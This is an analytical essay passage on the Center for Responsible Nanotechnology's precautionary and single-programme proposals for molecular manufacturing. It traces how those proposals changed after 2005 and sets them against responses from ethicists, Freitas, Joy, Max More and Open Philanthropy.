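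The proposal came with a conference paper on three kinds of problem: security, commerce, and information that anyone can copy. According to Phoenix and Treder's later summary, in the reading list for their 2008 chapter, the paper argued that these problems call for such different approaches that one organisation would find it very hard to handle them all without ethical conflicts. This argument raises a problem for *Safe Utilization*, in which a single library blocks weapons, enforces payments to inventors and gives away free designs.

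By 2005 Treder had become more cautious about the idea of a single programme. In his July talk, he said it "appears to be the safest solution", but only "in an ideal world". It would be an international project in which all countries agreed to develop the technology together, probably with a treaty organisation to administer some of the rules. The agreements would have to be in place before the technology, but he feared they would take longer. He also said a nanofactory could be as small as a penny, so a traveller could carry one across a border in a pocket and use it to build larger ones. He thought it might be impossible to control where the factories were.

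The reason for insisting on every country is clearer in *Revolution in a Box*, an interview CRN gave to the website WorldChanging (Cascio 2006). The founders restated the strict and active forms of precaution in almost the same words as in 2003. They also gave five meanings of "responsible" development: preventing a new arms race, preventing a monopoly, sharing the benefits widely, regulating effects on the environment, and avoiding severe economic and social disruption. Treder repeated the list that November in *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (Treder 2006).

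CRN's wording on monopoly covers "one nation, one bloc of nations, or one multinational corporation", which rules out a programme run by the United States or by a group of allies. Only a programme open to nearly everyone would be acceptable, and that is the hardest kind to set up. The Acheson-Lilienthal proposal, which Joy had recalled, called for a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons and failed.

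Membership for all would not remove the concentration of power either. Whoever held the signing codes could decide what every person on Earth was able to make, and could switch off any country's factories. A council of many governments might be safer than one government, but it would still concentrate that power in a single body. The participating countries would also learn how to build a nanofactory, which by CRN's own reasoning would make a second project easier for any of them that left. CRN could reply that members would watch one another and that outsiders would have even more reason to race. Both replies are plausible, but CRN needed to show that cooperation would discourage more rivals than it trained, and it did not do so in either the talk or the interview.

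### Second thoughts, 2006 to 2008

In the interview, CRN ended its answer about precaution with the need to find the least risky feasible plan. In 2003, it had followed this point by recommending a single programme. Its founders now said there would be "no simple solutions" and that the world would need a mixture of central rules and approaches that emerge without central direction.

They were also less sure about closed control. Cascio objected that restrictions on digital copying stop ordinary users but not professional pirates, and that openness often makes software safer. CRN replied that it was too early to dismiss all regulation from above. But it thought that preventing private ownership of nanofactories would be "likely impossible, and certainly oppressive", and that banning unrestricted ones without being able to prevent them would almost certainly be bad policy. It argued that even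 a worldwide dictatorship with total control would not be safe, because someone in power might do something extremely stupid. If only a thousand people or groups had the technology, there would already be a substantial danger of disaster, and CRN was not certain that a million or a billion would make it much worse.

This is hard to reconcile with *Safe Utilization*, which calls an unregulated nanofactory "horrifyingly dangerous in the wrong hands". If danger rises steeply with the first few owners and then levels off, a restricted design loses most of its value once it leaks to a few thousand people. CRN instead concluded that open design would probably add little danger to a world with leaks and would help people develop defences. Treder had already warned, in IEET's *A Time to Prepare*, that attempts at control might lead to abusive restrictions or an almost unstoppable black market.

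By then, CRN had handed much of the policy work to a task force of more than 60 experts, which it had set up in August 2005. The task force's first eleven essays came out in March 2006. Treder explained in *New nanotechnology analysis* (2006) that the plan was to define the challenges first.

Phoenix and Treder's plan changed most in their 2008 chapter, which does not restate the single programme. They name war and dictatorship as the greatest near-term threats and warn that trying to prevent one may lead to the other. Nuclear deterrence had involved two main powers whose weapons were slow and expensive to build. A race with nanofactories might involve many countries, and each could hide its factories and multiply its weapons quickly. A lead of a few months could be decisive, so whoever developed nanofactories first would have a strong incentive to take the technology away from everyone else.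 They add that this argument needs careful scrutiny, because it could provoke needless attacks if people believe it and it is wrong.

That incentive is a reason not to have a single programme unless it is under universal control. The programme would be designed to succeed first, and its members could use their lead to disarm the rest of the world. Phoenix and Treder mention new institutions that might hold central power without becoming oppressive, but say this approach has serious practical problems.

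Their other suggestions are more modest, and they call them "admittedly preliminary". One is to give the public something less powerful than a nanofactory. Secure factories would make blocks about a thousandth of a millimetre across, without the dangerous functions, and people would assemble products from them. In 2003 the blocks had been a design tool, and every household was to have locked fabricators. If the fabricators stayed in the secure factories, someone who broke into a home machine would gain much less. But a village could no longer copy its own factory and would depend on whoever supplied the blocks.

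The other suggestion is a research organisation that would develop defences and publish everything it learned. Groups could then protect themselves without doing their own military research, and openness might persuade others to trust the work. The organisation would help most if defence were cheap compared with attack, which the authors considered one of the biggest unanswered questions. Unlike the programme of 2003, it would still be useful if several countries had nanofactories.

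Phoenix and Treder do not describe any of this as the retraction Treder had promised if someone found a fundamental flaw. In *Small Machines, Big Choices*, written for a conference the same year, they said only that "some form of international regulation may be required". They still believed there was little time. The 2008 chapter calls it technically plausible that a programme begun around 2010, costing between $100 million and $1 billion, could develop molecular manufacturing before 2020. On Treder's slowest estimate, if governments had started building an international administration in 2003, it would have been ready in 2023.

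## How nanotechnology and risk writers responded, 2003 to 2026

Few writers seem to have answered the precaution paper directly. Others cited different CRN texts or never mentioned the group, so they mostly reached the views they share with CRN independently.

### Active precaution for nanomaterials

O'Mathúna (2011), an ethicist at Dublin City University, cited the paper in *Taking a precautionary approach to nanotechnology* for its distinction between strict and active precaution, and argued for an active form. But he wrote about nanomaterials, mainly carbon nanotubes, and did not discuss CRN's plan.

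Unlike Treder, O'Mathúna had data to work with, from studies of nanotubes. A 2009 review covered 21 animal and tissue studies, most of which had found statistically significant damage, although the reviewers could find no data on human exposure. Nanotubes had also caused mesothelioma, the cancer associated with asbestos, in animals. O'Mathúna thought this was enough to justify precaution. He favoured limits on workers' exposure, protective equipment and more toxicology, with rules that could be tightened or loosened as results came in. The active form of the precautionary principle therefore gives a fairly definite answer for nanotubes, which Treder never got from it for gray goo.

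O'Mathúna also required more evidence than Treder did. He wanted "reasonable grounds for concern" from at least a preliminary scientific evaluation, and he distrusted "what if" arguments about either harms or benefits. Treder had applied the principle to gray goo even though science could not say whether it was possible. By O'Mathúna's test, the principle probably doesn't cover gray goo, and it might not cover much of CRN's case about nanofactories either.

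A UNESCO expert group set a similar limit in 2005. *Precaution or Integrated Responsibility Approach to Nanovaccines in Fish Farming* (Myhr and Myskja, 2011) applies the group's version of the principle to nanoparticle vaccines for farmed salmon. Like CRN's active form, the UNESCO version requires people to assess inaction as well as action. But it covers only harm that is "scientifically plausible", which excludes hypotheses that depend on radically new and unfamiliar mechanisms. It is unclear whether a nanofactory would meet this test, because ribosomes are familiar but Drexler's dry mechanical chemistry is not.

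Later writers also used "active" differently from CRN. O'Mathúna treats it as another name for the weaker versions of the principle, whereas Myhr and Myskja call the strong versions "active in nature" because those versions require regulators to act.

Environmental groups wanted a stronger rule. In 2008 the International Center for Technology Assessment (ICTA) published a joint statement by several of them, which the law professor Perez quotes in *Precautionary Governance and the Limits of Scientific Knowledge*. The groups said that precaution "must be applied" because research suggested that at least some nanomaterials were likely to cause serious harm. They also wanted the public to take a full part in decisions. According to Perez, such demands assume that the risks are plausible and new in kind, that products are reaching the market faster than safety data, and that existing regulations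 have gaps. All three were reasonable assumptions about nanomaterials in 2008, and they make a good case for testing products such as sunscreen before they are sold.

Perez also points out that "irreversible" damage, one of the triggers in the Rio Declaration, can be a reason to wait as well as to act. Pollution may be permanent, which favours regulating early, but a power company that scraps its coal turbines cannot get its money back if the danger turns out to be imaginary, which favours learning more first. CRN's plan has a further difficulty because its precautionary measure was to build the machine, and people could not then unlearn how to do it.

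### Freitas, Joy and the question of defences

Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, came closer to CRN's own subject. He quotes the group's web page on the dangers of molecular manufacturing but does not cite its paper on precaution. He argues against blocking research because the attempt will fail and will slow down responsible groups, who would otherwise be developing defences, more than anyone else. He accepts that a permanent, universal ban might work in theory, but does not think it feasible.

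The second premise strengthens CRN's case considerably. In the earlier illustration, a programme that cut the chance of irresponsible development only from 0.9 to 0.6 was not worth having, because the expected harm was 50 units from proceeding and 45 from abstaining. If the programme also produced defences that halved the harm from irresponsible development, from 50 to 25, the expected harm from proceeding would fall to 20 + 25 × 0.6 = 35. Proceeding would then be the better choice, even though the programme deterred few rivals.

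Joy doubted that such defences were possible. Late in 2000 he replied to Freitas that a shield against global ecophagy looked "so outlandishly dangerous" that he could not imagine anyone trying to deploy it. The objection is serious if the shield is itself a swarm of machines loose in the environment, but it matters less for monitoring, which Freitas also wanted. By December 2003 Joy was telling Wired that people should do whatever they could to "give the good guys a head start". Freitas presents this as an admission, but it is one remark from an interview, and someone who still believed in relinquishment could have made it, since slowing the bad guys down would also do that.

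Freitas proposed that governments ban dangerous replicators and regulate the rest of the technology according to risk, as they already do with explosives. Anyone may buy a road flare, only licensed professionals may set off large fireworks, and treaties limit nuclear weapons to a handful of states. A safe replicator would receive its instructions by broadcast and would need a "vitamin", an ingredient it could neither make nor find in nature.

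The comparison with explosives has a weakness, because an unrestricted nanofactory, unlike a road flare or a missile, could make products in every class. Regulators would therefore have to put the factory itself in one of the strictest classes. The result would be something like CRN's locked design, although Freitas does not ask for a single programme.

One of his footnotes gives an example that supports precaution better than he suggests. The first patented engineered organism was a microbe that ate oil. The US government then barred engineered microbes from use outside sealed laboratories, which set back the clean-up of oil spills by a few years. Scientists instead improved oil-eating bacteria without genetic engineering, and after field trials in 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency reported that the method cost about a fifth as much as earlier ones. The narrow ban had pushed people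 towards a less risky alternative, much as CRN's active form of the principle recommends, and it did little lasting damage because such an alternative existed.

Armies have better weapons to build than replicators, so banning replicators would not restrain them. Some writers had started from the military danger instead. Mark Gubrud gave a conference paper on nanotechnology and international security in 1997, five years before CRN was founded. The physicist Jürgen Altmann, who published on military uses of nanotechnology in 2004, has argued for preventive arms control, in which states agree to limit particular weapons before anyone deploys them.

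This approach has the advantage of needing neither a single developer nor a central library of everything people may make. But inspectors can count missiles because missiles take years to build. A country with nanofactories could comply with a treaty until the week it decided to break it, so inspectors would find nothing before then. A treaty might work better against weapons that need long, visible testing.

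### More's alternative to precaution

In *The Proactionary Principle*, the philosopher Max More wanted to replace precaution altogether. He chaired the Extropy Institute, which promoted using technology to overcome human limits. His draft came out of a 2004 meeting at which Freitas was a keynote participant. It puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a restriction. More would consider restrictions only where the possible harm is severe and significantly probable. He gives known threats priority over hypothetical ones, and irreversible harms priority over temporary ones.

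More calls all versions of the precautionary principle inadequate and lists six faults, including that the principle ignores the benefits of technology and assumes restrictions do no harm. Treder had made much the same complaints about the strict form. These two complaints do not apply to the active form, which takes the risks of inaction into account, so More has not refuted every version.

The main disagreement is over who bears the burden of proof. Treder does not say, but the handbook he relied on places it on the developer. When nobody can prove either safety or danger, as with nanofactories, the outcome depends on who bears that burden. Developers who bear it may have to stop, whereas More's rule lets them go ahead in as many laboratories as they like. CRN's plan would let one programme go ahead, stop the others and lock everyone's factory. More would presumably ask CRN to prove that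 each of those restrictions was necessary, and CRN had only design studies and estimates as evidence.

He also prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. This is sensible for a bad pesticide, but it needs survivors and someone able to pay.

More and Treder spoke at the same workshop in July 2005, and their talks appear consecutively in the journal issue by Hughes and colleagues. More cites no CRN text in his talk. Treder called for a treaty organisation, while More warned that global regulation could impose the most restrictive policies on everyone and would help least against the worst dangers, because nobody would submit a terrorist device to a regulator. That is a good objection to licensing products one by one, but a weaker one to CRN's design, in which the factory itself would block the order for such a device.

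More argued in the same talk that regulators lean towards caution because the public blames them for approving a harmful drug but never hears about a good one they turned down. His example was thalidomide, which he thought the US Food and Drug Administration had approved. The agency's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had actually held the drug back for lack of evidence that it was safe, and President Kennedy gave her a medal for it in 1962. The medal fits More's point about incentives, but the case counts against requiring regulators to prove danger.

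*Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle 2013), which does not discuss CRN, argues that the precautionary and proactionary principles differ less than More believed. Holbrook and Briggle think both sides want some knowledge before acting and disagree about how much. More had written that people should let a thousand flowers bloom and weed as necessary, whereas a precautionary gardener would inspect the seeds. But More allows restrictions on probable and severe harms, and many defenders of precaution already count the risks of inaction. Officials could therefore start from either principle and write similar rules. Holbrook and Briggle would rather ask who should pay to reduce the uncertainty, who should bear which risks and who should repair any damage.

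This is convincing for fracking, their main example, because a company can drill some wells and people can see what happens. It is less convincing for the first unrestricted nanofactory. If one copy is enough to end all control, as Phoenix and Treder thought, nobody can weed out the harms afterwards, and the dispute is then mostly about how much to find out beforehand.

Holbrook and Briggle also warn that people may choose a principle to suit what they already want. They note that the Sierra Club is precautionary about fracking and proactionary about solar power. A critic could say something similar about CRN, which wanted responsible development and endorsed the form of precaution that allowed it.

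### Can precaution forbid everything?

Treder objected that the strict form ignores the risks of inaction. Philosophers went further and argued that such a rule contradicts itself. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, sets out the problem without mentioning CRN. If a rule forbids whatever might cause serious harm, it forbids both acting and holding back when either might cause such harm.

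Holding back can do harm by forgoing benefits or by creating new harms. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein stressed the lost benefits, noting that long drug trials protect some patients from bad drugs but deprive others of good ones. The philosopher Neil Manson was more concerned with new harms. Sharp cuts in American carbon emissions, for example, might conceivably cause a depression and even bring down American democracy.

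John Weckert and Jim Moor tried to solve the paradox in a 2006 paper on precaution and nanotechnology, which Clarke discusses. Applied to a nanofactory, their version of it runs as follows:

1. Building a nanofactory might cause harm.
2. The principle therefore says not to build it.
3. But the nanofactory might also remove some existing harm, for instance by making cheap medicines.
4. Not building it would let that harm continue.
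5. So if the principle rules out building the nanofactory, it should also rule out not building it.

Weckert and Moor's solution is to rank duties. A negative duty is a duty not to cause harm, and a positive duty is a duty to do good. Letting a child drown is terrible, but drowning her is worse. Duties to prevent harm that one's own past conduct may cause rank in between. Someone who took down a sign warning of deep water has a stronger duty to rescue the child than a passer-by has. Since negative duties generally weigh more, they would avoid causing harm even if that meant losing a benefit.

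Clarke makes two replies. First, the ranking doesn't help when both choices involve the same kind of duty. The United States helped cause climate change, but it also helped create the social conditions in which drastic cuts might lead to unrest, so it has an intermediate duty on each side. Second, negative duties don't always take priority. Suppose a well-meaning bystander is about to set off a bomb, and the only way to stop him is to knock him out with a rock. Most people would throw the rock. Once exceptions like this are possible, officials can't rely on a simple test and have to make a moral judgement in each case.

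Weckert and Moor's ranking would count against CRN's programme, which might cause harm directly, through leaks or accidents, whereas abstaining would only fail to prevent harm done by others. CRN needs an argument like Clarke's bomb case, in which a great many lives outweigh the duty not to cause harm. It might also appeal to the intermediate duty, because people who have published nanofactory designs may owe the world some help with defences.

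The active form avoids the paradox. Clarke explains that the contradiction arises when people apply a rule to one action at a time, and that a rule for comparing several options avoids it. Treder's instruction to find the least risky feasible plan is a rule of that kind, so it always yields a choice if people can rank the risks. But there may be no agreed way to say whether war or dictatorship, Phoenix and Treder's worst cases, is worse.

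Clarke thinks that weak versions of the precautionary principle amount to cost-benefit analysis done properly, and the active form comes close to this. The active form is a sound reminder to count uncertain dangers and the dangers of doing nothing, but it does not supply the missing probabilities.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner had tried to avoid probabilities by reviving maximin. He limited it to cases where probabilities are unknown, the outcomes considered are realistic, some options could end unacceptably, and people care little for gains above the guaranteed minimum. Clarke objects that the last condition excludes most real disputes, such as the one over genetically modified crops, where both sides care about feeding people. The same condition excludes CRN's case, since CRN cared a great deal about medicine and poverty. This exclusion helps CRN, because maximin favoured abstaining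 in the earlier illustration.

### The technology and CRN after 2008

Treder later became managing director of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Phoenix stayed involved with CRN longer. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) describes him as still directing the group's research.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, considered whether to fund work on molecular manufacturing, by then usually called "atomically precise manufacturing". It was "highly uncertain" how to weigh the risks and benefits of speeding up the technology, and it doubted that policy research would achieve much until there was more agreement on whether the technology could work. CRN, by contrast, had argued that people must start building institutions before the science is settled because building them takes so long. CRN is right if the warning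 time will be short, but Open Philanthropy had many other causes to fund, most of which did not depend on a machine that might be impossible.

Expert reviews had not settled the question. In a 2006 report, the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rates or efficiency of the systems he proposed. It recommended funding experiments. Britain's Royal Society was dismissive, though Open Philanthropy found that it had given the subject only two pages and seemed to be criticising an older version of the idea.

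Most of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought some form of the technology was possible in principle. Drexler and Phoenix said developing it might take less than a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. The physicists Richard Jones and Philip Moriarty and the scientific adviser Adam Marblestone expected it to take longer. The shorter estimate is hard to test because nobody was making the effort it assumes. Only a few small non-profit organisations were working explicitly on the subject.

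Treder made a more modest forecast, that complex molecular work would be common in fields from biology to electronics "within at most a few decades". If that means thirty years, the forecast runs until 2033. It had largely come true in biology and medicine by the early 2020s, when doctors were treating patients with gene editing and companies had made billions of doses of vaccine from messenger RNA made to a chosen sequence. It fits electronics less well. Chipmakers lay down films one atomic layer at a time, but they mostly use simple molecules.

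These successes did not produce a nanofactory, and most of the biological ones work in water, where Smalley had said precise chemistry was possible. Drexler hoped to begin with such "soft" machines and use them to build hard, dry ones. Jones told Open Philanthropy that he could not see how anyone would make that transition, though he could not rule it out. Treder had taken progress in the enabling fields as a reason to think molecular manufacturing would arrive sooner or later. If Jones is right, those fields could keep advancing for a long time without leading to it.

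Treder also expected military rivalry to drive development. Twelve years later, Open Philanthropy found little coordinated effort of any kind. A secret programme would not have shown up in its interviews, and governments may have held back because they doubted the machine would work. In that case, the race could still begin once somebody showed that it worked.
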